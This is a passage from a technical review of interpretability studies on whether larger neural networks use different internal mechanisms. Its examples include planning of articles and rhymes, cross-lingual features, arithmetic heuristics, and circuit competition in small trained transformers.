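In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the accountant prompt, features for accounting activate features that raise the score of "accountant", which in turn activate features that raise the score of "an". The calculated effects are exact for the simplified network, but they leave out any effect a feature has by changing where attention heads attend. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested the circuits by changing the features' activations and observing the model's output.

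### "A" or "an"

The main task had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". Each prompt began with one completed example.

| Qwen3 model | Correct when the answer is "a" | Correct when the answer is "an" | Planning features on "an" items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always | Never | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Above 80% | Below 80%, rising with size | Many when the model is right, fewer when it is wrong |
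| 14B | Above 80% | Above 80% | Many in both cases |

By always writing "a", the two smallest models got 77% of the items right without having to consider the noun.

The small models failed even when they could work out what came next. A second task used sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", which the model should continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly wrote "are". But when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. The small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use its result to choose the verb. When the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were given the wrong verb, they often changed the number to agree with it.

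Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features cause the choice of article. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the prompt's last word and either raised the score of the planned noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They set these features to zero on the items a model got right, and multiplied them by five on the items it got wrong. On "an" items, zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying them raised it sharply. On "a" items, neither change had much effect. Boosting random features did not help.

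An accounting feature might favour "an" directly, because "an" and "accountant" often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others. The effects were much weaker, so the route through the intermediate features for "a" and "an" matters. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit spanning two tokens. They think this unlikely because the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where such a unit is less plausible. Either way, the look-ahead extends only one word past the next token.

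### Do all sizes write "a" for the same reason?

Models of every size write "a", and they may all do so by the same default. Disabling the planning features hardly changed the probability of "a", even in the models that plan, so the interventions do not support a mechanism shift in which only the larger models plan "a". If the default is shared, planning would matter only when a model has to override it.

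The interventions don't rule out a shift either, because removing a contribution can barely change a probability that is near 100%. Suppose the model's default score for "a" is 3 higher than for "an", and planning adds 4 to the score of the correct article. If the noun needs "an", the model gives "an" a probability of 73% with planning and 5% without it. If the noun needs "a", the probability of "a" is 99.9% with planning and 95% without it. Removing planning lowers the probability by 68 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second, even though planning adds the same amount to the score in both. Hanna and Ameisen reported changes in probability, but changes in the scores would be a better test.

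Another of their measurements supports the shared default. They calculated the share of the influence on the output that passes through the planning features. On "an" items, this share was larger when the model was right than when it was wrong, as we would expect if planning produces the correct answer. On "a" items, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, although about as many planning features were active.

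The smallest and largest models clearly use different mechanisms on the "an" items, but they also give different answers, so this is a capability gap. On the "an" items that the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all get right, the evidence points to one mechanism, because planning features are active in all three models and disabling them lowers the probability of "an". When the 4B and 8B models fail, they have far fewer planning features active, and boosting the ones they have improves their answers. These two models seem to have a weaker version of the larger model's mechanism.

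The size at which planning becomes reliable also depends on the task and the training. The base models gave "an" more often than the instruction-tuned models at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up, but the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning. When the models had to choose between "el" and "la" in Spanish, correct use of "la" rose with size but never passed 60%, and the models had few planning features for the nouns.

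They also tested ten Chinese sentences that needed different measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping in the planning features from another sentence produced that sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

### Planning a rhyme

Choosing an article takes very little foresight. A rhyming couplet allows a longer plan, because a poet who knows the last word of a line can build the whole line towards it.

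Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead.

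They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in Qwen3, using 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel was enough. Its circuits usually worked differently from Haiku's:

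1. The model begins the second line with little planning.
2. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line end make attention heads look back at the end of the first line.
3. The heads bring forward features for the rhyming sound, and these raise the scores of words that fit.

These circuits still involve forward planning. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the first line's rhyming sound with those for another sound, the 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the model supply it again with the replacement still in place. If the rest of the line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often with this line than with the original one, but there was no difference.

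A few of the 14B model's circuits contained features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote it and seemed to prepare short phrases like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while the models continued children's stories. Larger models adapted their wording to fit the word more often, but only 10% of the 14B model's outputs had adapted wording, contained the word and made sense.

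#### Evidence of planning from 1 billion parameters

By contrast, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reported planning in all 23 models it tested, though the planning was weaker in the smaller ones. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Their method needs no transcoder. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with that sound. To steer the model from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they added the vector

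s = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. In most models this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model had rhymed without steering.

They tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then letting the model fill in the missing word without steering. After "Soaring above bathed in a golden", the model is likely to write "light" even though nothing in the prompt calls for a rhyme. Every model filled in a word with the original rhyming sound more often than chance. This could be because a first line ending in "night" also suggests a topic in which "light" is a likely word. But lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate, even though their first lines had been written for another sound.

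The two couplet tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place when the model chose the last word, so the steering could have determined the rhyme regardless of the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues removed both, so only the words of the second line could guide the choice. Hanna and Ameisen also note that their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. Their result is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3 does no backward planning in couplets.

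The steering results also have a weakness. Steering on the last word usually worked best in the lower layers, where it may change how the model represents the word it has just read. The model would then behave as if the first line had ended in another sound, and might not form its plan until later. Steering at the line break avoids this problem, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Since the study included larger Qwen models, where steering works seems to depend on more than size.

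Maar and colleagues traced how the plan reaches later words in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the end of the first line. Patching only these heads' outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect in four couplets.

They also steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart" by adding the vector at the end of the question. In all 23 models, steering from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" made "an" less common and "a" more common. So a representation of the coming noun can affect the article even in a model with 1 billion parameters. Without steering, such a model may not use the representation strongly enough to affect the article, and Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models did not. Together, the studies suggest that planning becomes stronger as models grow and doesn't begin at any single size.

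### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues made one direct comparison between Haiku and a smaller model. They wanted to know whether a model represents the same meaning in the same way in English, French and Chinese. They took paragraphs on many topics, translated them, and recorded which transcoder features were active anywhere in each version. For two languages and one layer, the overlap is

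|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of features active in the two versions. If 300 features are active in English, 300 in French and 150 in both, the overlap is 150/450, or one third. As a baseline, they calculated the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs.

In both models, the middle layers shared the most features between languages. Haiku shared more than the smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku.

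This could be a change of representation, from separate features for each language to shared ones. But a feature can be active without affecting the output, and the overlap also depends on how each transcoder divides activations into features. Interventions showed that Haiku uses some of its shared features. When Haiku had to give the opposite of "small", researchers replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in all three languages. To establish a mechanism shift, researchers would need to repeat this intervention in the smaller model, using words whose opposites both models can give in all three languages.

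### How models do arithmetic

The evidence does not support the idea that arithmetic requires a general procedure, such as column addition, or that larger models are the ones that learn it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up the last digit of the sum of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, which is 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When they asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match either route.

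*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger collection of such rules in Llama 3 8B. The researchers used prompts like "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to 1,000, which this model reads as single tokens. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs build up the answer from about layer 16 of 32. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance.

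Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Many follow a narrow rule. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers. Each rule adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

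They also analysed Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and reported similar results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model therefore still relied on heuristics, as the 8-billion-parameter one did, rather than a general algorithm, at least for sums with numbers this small. The smallest of the four models has about 6 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether much smaller models use the same method. The researchers also used only prompts that a model answered correctly. This keeps the behaviour constant but excludes harder sums that only the larger model might solve.

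Other researchers emphasise periodic representations of numbers, in which the representation repeats at regular intervals. With a period of 10, a number n corresponds to the point

(cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

on a circle, so 6, 36 and 46 all share one point. A model could then find the last digit of a sum by adding angles. A 6 is six tenths of a turn and a 9 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the point for 5. Haiku's lookup gives the same digit by a different algorithm, and small networks trained on modular addition can use rotations of this kind.

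Zhou and colleagues (2024) found periodic features in language models they had fine-tuned on addition. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one part of a more complex mechanism. Describing neurons by narrow rules is compatible with describing them as periodic, because a neuron that responds to every number ending in 6 fits both descriptions. Neither study shows that models change from one kind of representation to the other as they get larger.

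### Does size reorganise reasoning?

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes the broadest claim of this kind, that scale "restructures" reasoning. Anderson compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B on problems in law, science, mathematics and programming, with both models writing out their reasoning. The main measure was the number of principal components needed to account for 95% of the variation in the models' final-layer activations. For law, this number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, a change Anderson calls "crystallization". For science and mathematics, it hardly changed.

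The design does not support a conclusion about how the models reason. Anderson calculated this measure at the last token of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning, so it describes how the prompts differ at that point. The study included no interventions, and the two models differ in release as well as size.

The starting value of 501 is also questionable. It is identical for law in the 8B model and for mathematics in both models, although the datasets differ and the larger model's activations have twice as many dimensions. The ratio of this measure to its equivalent within single answers is also 9.82 in all three cases. Such exact agreement suggests a limit or an error in the calculation. If so, the apparent fall from 501 to 274 may have nothing to do with the models.

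## How does competition between circuits decide which mechanism a network learns?

Comparing trained models can show that a larger one works differently, but not why. One hypothesis is that training can build several circuits for the same task, which then compete to determine the output, and that the network's size affects which one wins. Researchers test this on very small networks, which they can train many times while changing one condition at a time.

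Size could affect the outcome in three ways. It could determine whether a circuit fits in the network, since a narrow network may be unable to store a long list of answers. It could change how large a circuit's weights must be to reach a given accuracy. Or it could change how fast each circuit forms. A circuit that already gives good answers leaves little error for training to correct, so a slower circuit may never develop.

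The explanations all predict that networks of a certain size end up with a certain circuit, but they differ in what would change the result. If the network is too small for a circuit, more training won't produce it. If the circuit fits but uses too many resources for the benefit it brings, changing the data could make it useful enough to learn. If the network learned a competing circuit first, slowing the development of that competitor should lead the network to learn the original circuit instead.

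### The cost of memorising

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed the efficiency account in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Grokking occurs when a small network learns to answer every training example correctly but fails on new ones, then begins to get the new ones right after much more training on the same examples. Varma and colleagues propose that such a network has both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, each of which gives the right answers on the training examples. They use "circuit" loosely for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits.

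The quantity that training minimises has two parts:

loss = prediction error + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here θ is the vector of all the network's parameters, ‖θ‖ is its length (the parameter norm), and α sets the strength of weight decay. Larger logits make correct answers more confident and reduce the prediction error, but they usually require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters.

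Suppose that the two circuits use separate parameters, and that one unit of logit requires a norm of 1 in the generalising circuit and 2 in the memorising one. If the norm grows in proportion to the logit, the penalty on the squared norm for producing logits g and m is g² + 4m². For a fixed total g + m, this penalty is lowest when g is four times m, so a weak memorising circuit remains. In a simple two-layer network, however, doubling every parameter quadruples the output, so the penalty becomes g + 4m. This is lowest when m is zero and the generalising circuit produces the whole logit. Varma and colleagues show that both outcomes are possible in their simplified model.

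Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit must store each additional example, while a generalising circuit handles new examples without changing, so the generalising circuit is more efficient above some critical dataset size. Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to form more slowly than the memorising one. In a simulation where both circuits formed at the same speed, the network generalised without a delay.

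Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two behaviours they had not seen reported before, then observed both. In the first, "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a dataset below the critical size. In the second, "semi-grokking", a network trained on a dataset near the critical size reaches middling accuracy on new examples, 83% in one case. Speed alone does not easily explain ungrokking, because the network already has the generalising circuit when it starts training on the smaller dataset.

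The theory concerns the size of the dataset, not the size of the network. If a wider network could store examples more efficiently, its critical dataset size would be higher, but the theory does not establish that it can.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, count a solution's complexity against it and also vary the width of the network. They trained small transformers on three kinds of task. In the simplest, there are D urns, each with its own mixture of ball types. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one urn, and the network has to predict the next ball.

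A memorising predictor stores the mixture of each of the D training urns. It works out which urn the sequence probably came from and predicts from that urn's mixture. A generalising predictor counts the balls drawn so far and predicts from the counts, so it also works for urns outside the training set. Both use the prompt, so both count as in-context learning.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorising predictor is σ(η), where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and

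η = γN^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities, estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the network's predictions.

Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the generalising predictor because it doesn't need a list of urns. The memorising predictor has lower loss, though, and this advantage accumulates until the network switches to it. Adding urns lengthens the list and delays the switch more than proportionally. If there are so many urns that the two predictors give nearly the same answers, the network may never switch.

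The formula fits well. With only three constants fitted across 11 training runs, the weight it predicted for memorising correlated at 0.98 or more with how closely the network's output matched the memorising predictor's.

Grokking happens in the opposite order, with memorising first, because the networks memorise different things. In grokking, the network sees the same examples repeatedly and stores their answers. The memorising and generalising circuits both fit those examples perfectly, so the network eventually settles on the simpler one. In the urn task, every sequence is new and the network stores the urns. Memorising the urns gives better predictions than counting, so the better fit eventually outweighs the extra complexity.

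When Wurgaft and colleagues made the MLPs wider, the networks memorised more, and the fitted value of β fell exponentially with width. Because β is an exponent, a small change in it can greatly change the complexity penalty. In a hypothetical case where the memorising predictor has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the generalising one 1,000, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the penalty from about 47 to 17. With α at 0.5, the network would then switch to memorising about eight times sooner.

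Wurgaft and colleagues estimated β from the networks' behaviour, so its decline in wider networks may only restate the finding that these networks memorise more. It doesn't show that they memorise more because they penalise complexity less. The researchers also did not look at the networks' weights, so the networks are known to match the predictors only in behaviour. They regard the assumed link between a predictor's complexity and the penalty it carries in a transformer as a crucial limitation.

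### Four algorithms for one task

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used a task with more possible solutions. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains, which move between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and was described by a 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities. They drew between 4 and 2,048 random tables and generated each 512-state training sequence from one of them.

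| Algorithm | What it counts in the prompt | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | How often each state occurs | From the stored tables whose long-run frequencies fit the counts |
| Bigram retrieval | How often each state follows each other state | From the stored tables whose transitions fit the counts |
| Unigram inference | How often each state occurs | In proportion to the counts |
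| Bigram inference | How often each state follows each other state | From a new table built from the counts |

The retrieval algorithms give the move from state i to state j a probability proportional to

p₁L₁T₁(i,j) + p₂L₂T₂(i,j) + …

with one term for each training chain. T₁ is the first chain's table, p₁ is how often that chain appears in training, and L₁ is the probability of the prompt under that chain. Bigram retrieval calculates L₁ from the transitions in the prompt, while unigram retrieval uses only how common each state is. Bigram inference needs no stored tables and estimates the probability as

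(1 + c(i,j)) / (10 + c(i))

where c(i) is the number of times the prompt has moved on from state i, and c(i,j) is how many of those moves went to state j. If state 3 has had 20 successors and 8 of them were state 7, the estimate for state 7 is 9/30, or 30%.

On a long prompt from a training chain, bigram retrieval and bigram inference make nearly the same predictions, because the transition frequencies counted in the prompt come close to those in the stored table. Their predictions differ on a prompt from a new chain. Park and colleagues tested this with the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2. When bigram inference dominated, the network continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After more training, bigram retrieval dominated, and accuracy fell to one third because the network generated a sequence from the most similar training chain.

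#### How to draw the phase diagram

To find out which algorithm a network uses, Park and colleagues ran two tests at many points in training and for each number of chains:

1. They shuffled the states in the prompt. This destroys the information about transitions but leaves the frequencies unchanged, so it should harm only the bigram algorithms.
2. They gave the network a prompt from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of random tables. If they were, the network was probably retrieving.

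The two scores divide a map of training steps against number of chains into four regions, or phases. As a check, the researchers fitted the network's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. The fit was almost exact, and the same algorithms dominated in each region as the scores had indicated. Weights fitted on training chains also predicted fairly well how the network would perform on new chains.

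Networks trained on few chains ended up retrieving, while those trained on many ended up inferring. With 64 chains, a network went from unigram inference to bigram inference, then began to drift towards bigram retrieval after about 1,000 steps. The loss on training chains fell smoothly during this change, so the change could not be detected from that curve alone.

There is some evidence of the change inside the networks. In those trained on 4 chains, Park and colleagues could partly reconstruct the stored tables from single MLP neurons, with an error of 0.09 for training chains and 0.17 for new ones. With 2,048 chains, where inference dominated, the errors were almost equal, at 0.17 and 0.18. During bigram inference, the second layer had the attention pattern of an induction head, but its attention became nearly uniform when retrieval took over.

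#### What happens in a wider network

Park and colleagues then widened the embedding (the vector for each token) from 64 numbers to 256. Bigram inference now appeared only with at least 1,024 training chains, 16 times as many as before. They saw no reason the wider network couldn't represent bigram inference, so they concluded that its retrieval mechanism forms relatively faster and takes over before inference can develop.

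They did not test this explanation separately, and their other results also fit a difference in storage. When they shrank the hidden layer of the MLPs to a sixteenth of its usual size, training on 32 chains was enough for bigram inference to appear. When they made it four times larger, a network trained on 64 chains never showed bigram inference. A larger MLP may learn the tables faster, but it can also store more of them, or store them more efficiently.

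The effect of width also depends on whether the networks are trained with the same computation or for the same number of steps. Park and colleagues first gave every network the same computation, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so a network four times as wide gets about a sixteenth of the training steps. When they instead trained every network for 10,000 steps, the trend reversed, and larger networks performed better on new chains.

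They set this second result aside because larger networks learn more per step. But matching networks by computation doesn't fully isolate width either, because it trains the larger networks on much less data.

### A race between two circuits

The clearest evidence that speed can decide the mechanism comes from Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They reproduced the four phases and traced the circuit behind each. Bigram inference uses an induction head. Bigram retrieval uses what they call a task recognition head:

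1. The first attention layer and MLP encode each pair of neighbouring states.
2. The second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence to form a task vector, which identifies the chain.
3. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one.

When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network predicted from the second chain's table. So retrieval and inference use different algorithms, rather than differing only in their outputs on new chains.

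Gibson and colleagues kept the transformer's width at 64 and varied the number of training chains. At about 94 chains, the mechanism the networks learned switched sharply from retrieval to an induction head. Few networks were intermediate, even at the threshold. Of 64 networks started from different random seeds, some formed an induction head early in training and the rest still had none after 50,000 steps.

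They explain this with a simple model in which the network's prediction is

ϑ × (prediction of circuit A) + (1 − ϑ) × (prediction of circuit B)

Training raises ϑ, the weight on A, whenever A makes the better prediction. A's learning signal is proportional to ϑ, and B's is proportional to 1 − ϑ. If ϑ rises to 0.9, B gets only a ninth of A's signal. A small early lead can therefore determine which mechanism the network learns, even if B would have been more accurate in the end. Adding more chains slows memorisation but hardly changes how long the induction head takes to form, so beyond some number of chains the network learns the induction head instead of memorising.

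They tested the explanation by changing the speed at which each circuit was learned. Slowing only the learning of previous-state attention, which the induction head needs, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the second MLP which chain had generated the sequence sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold. The first intervention changed only how fast some parameters learned. Both circuits still fitted in the network and needed the same resources as before, so speed must have caused that shift.

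This makes Park and colleagues' explanation more plausible, because anything that speeds up memorisation should raise the threshold. But it does not confirm the explanation, because Gibson and colleagues did not test whether width changes the speed of either circuit.

Circuits can also cooperate. Bigram retrieval and bigram inference both begin with a head that attends to the previous state. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines a task that a network can solve either from its weights or from the prompt. The networks eventually combined the two, and cooperation between strategies may explain why in-context learning appeared for a time before another strategy replaced it.

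#### When the chains no longer fit

A network that first learns an induction head may still memorise the chains later. Gibson and colleagues found that this delay grew steeply with the number of chains, and they estimate that memorisation would never happen above about 7,000 chains. A second method gave a limit of about 5,000. Both numbers are extrapolations, because a network that has not yet memorised its chains might do so with longer training.

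They attribute this second threshold to limited capacity, and tested this by varying the size of a simplified retrieval circuit. The maximum number of chains grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, until the vector had about 100 numbers, one for each entry in a chain's table. Removing a hidden layer from the MLP that reads the vector lowered the maximum by a factor of ten. In this case, a larger network can learn a mechanism that a smaller one lacks the capacity for.

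In the same experiments, size also affected whether the stripped-down circuit could generalise to new chains. With a task vector of at least 100 numbers and enough training chains, it learned to predict them almost as well as bigram inference does, although it has no induction head. A mechanism shift could therefore occur between two networks that both generalise to new chains, one with an induction head and the other with a task vector.

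The standard width of 64 is below 100, but Park and colleagues' wider network has a width of 256. In the bigram-inference phase, the wider network could in principle use a different circuit from the narrower one. This is a conjecture, and the phase diagram cannot test it because the diagram depends only on the networks' predictions.

### Why do language models show the opposite trend?

In most of these experiments, wider networks rely more on what they have stored, although larger language models often relied less on their stored associations in the flipped-label tests. The trend in language models has exceptions, including GPT-3 and the small Gemma models, but it is strong enough in PaLM to need an explanation. Several explanations are possible, all of them conjectures.

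The comparisons may differ in which aspect of training they hold equal. The PaLM models share their training data, so comparing them is more like Park and colleagues' comparison at equal training steps than their comparison at equal computation. At equal steps, larger networks did better on new chains, which agrees with the language model results. However, Wurgaft and colleagues also tracked behaviour by training step, and they found that wider MLPs memorise more.

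These two results may be compatible if width has two effects. It could make storage easier, which helps retrieval, and make slow-forming circuits appear in fewer steps, which helps inference. The second effect would hardly matter in the urn task, because counting balls doesn't need an induction head. In the Markov task, it could outweigh the first early in training, before retrieval catches up. If language model training ends during that early period, larger models would rely more on the prompt.

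Data diversity could also grow with model size. By Park and colleagues' figures, a network four times as wide still learns bigram inference if it trains on 16 times as many chains. Larger language models often train on more text, which may contain more kinds of task. This difference in data could matter in comparisons between model families, but it can't explain the trend within PaLM, where all sizes trained on the same data.

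"Stored knowledge" may also mean different things in the two cases. In the flipped-label tests, it is a fixed association between a label word and a kind of text. In the toy models, it is a set of learned tasks, and the network uses the prompt to select one. A large language model could follow flipped labels in the same way, by recognising "give the opposite label" as a task it has seen before. Pan and colleagues raised a similar possibility for abstract labels. If so, larger models would follow the flips because they have stored more tasks, and the two trends would be consistent.

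The evidence from attention heads fits this last idea. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot answers in larger models depend more on function-vector heads, relative to induction heads. A function vector is similar to the task vector in the toy retrieval circuit, so a shift towards function-vector heads resembles a shift towards retrieval. The analogy is loose, because Gibson and colleagues showed that a task vector can also support generalisation to new tasks.

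Park and colleagues gave their Markov task to three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. When the prompt did not mention Markov chains, the larger models' predictions were closer to the true probabilities. Their accuracy lay between that of unigram and bigram inference. The researchers had generated the chains at random, so the models could not have memorised their transition probabilities. The result shows that larger language models are better at inferring a pattern when they have nothing relevant to retrieve, but it does not show whether they would infer or retrieve if the two gave different answers.

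To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary model size, data diversity and training length independently, then test the models on prompts whose examples contradict their stored knowledge. Wurgaft and colleagues came close to this design by varying MLP width, the number of tasks and the number of training steps, but their tasks have no equivalent of a label word with a prior meaning.

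## Do wider or deeper small networks learn different algorithms for the same task?

In the Markov experiments, retrieval and inference made similar predictions on familiar chains but different ones on new chains. Modular addition allows a stricter comparison, because researchers can test every possible input. A second task, linear regression from examples in a prompt, has several textbook solutions with known formulas. Depth and width affect which of these solutions a network's predictions resemble.

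### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with p = 59, which allows 3,481 pairs of numbers. They trained each network on 80% of the pairs and kept it only if it got all the others right.

Many of these networks represent numbers periodically, as points on a circle, with a at

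(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers wind round the circle before returning to the start. A network can then find the sum in two ways.

The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in earlier work, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, since cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Attention can do this because it multiplies one quantity computed from the input by another. The logit for each possible answer c is then proportional to

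cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which needs only addition. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre at half the required angle. It can be on either side of the centre. Modulo 12, both 3 + 5 and 10 + 10 give 8, but the first midpoint lies towards 4 and the second towards 10, directly opposite. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the pizza. The network treats them alike by taking absolute values, and it doubles the angle using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. An MLP can compute absolute values easily. The logit for c is proportional to

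|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With p = 12 and w = 2π/12, each step is 30 degrees. For 3 + 5, both algorithms give their highest score to 8. The clock's score is 1, and the pizza's is cos 30°, or 0.87, because the numbers are 60 degrees apart and the midpoint lies halfway between them. For 1 + 7, the clock's score for 8 is still 1, but the pizza's score is zero for every answer because 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is at the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, although their sum is 10.

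Real networks combine several frequencies, which can cover for each other. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite. If two numbers differ by 29, the pizza factor is only 0.03 at frequency 1, but it is above 0.99 at frequency 2. (This would not rescue 1 + 7 modulo 12, where every odd frequency gives zero and every even one gives 8 and 2 the same score.)

### How to tell them apart

The networks give the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues compared them using two measures that depend on more than the answers. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. It is the cosine similarity of the two responses, averaged over many inputs. A pizza network adds the vectors, so the same change to either one has the same effect, and the similarity is 1. In a clock network, the effect of changing one vector depends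 on the other.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses the logits of the correct answers:

q = (average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

where the spread is the standard deviation. In a pizza network, the difference largely determines the logit, so q is low, typically below 0.4. In a clock network it is typically higher.

The table compares a network with normal attention to one whose attention always gives both numbers the same weight. For the last row, the researchers kept only the number vectors' six main components, which contain three circles.

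| Measure | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle kept, the first network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the second network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's logits from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

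These tests are stronger than comparing answers, but they mostly concern inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues also traced the weights of one simpler network, without attention, and found the pizza computation there.

### The effect of width and depth

To see when each algorithm appears, they trained networks between the two extremes. A setting called the attention rate, α, mixes normal attention weights M with constant ones J:

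M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

One-layer transformers with a width of 128 learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. When the researchers varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock. So at some attention rates, a narrow network learns the clock and a wide one learns the pizza, though both solve the task perfectly. Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight remains a single number.

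This trend suggests that a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with normal attention. To check, they trained networks with a width of 1,024 and, after several tries, found one that met their definition of a pizza.

This is close to the ideal test for a mechanism shift, because only the width changed while the data, number of training steps and answers stayed the same. However, the networks also shared a learning rate and weight decay, which can affect wide and narrow networks differently. The boundary is therefore an effect of width under one training recipe.

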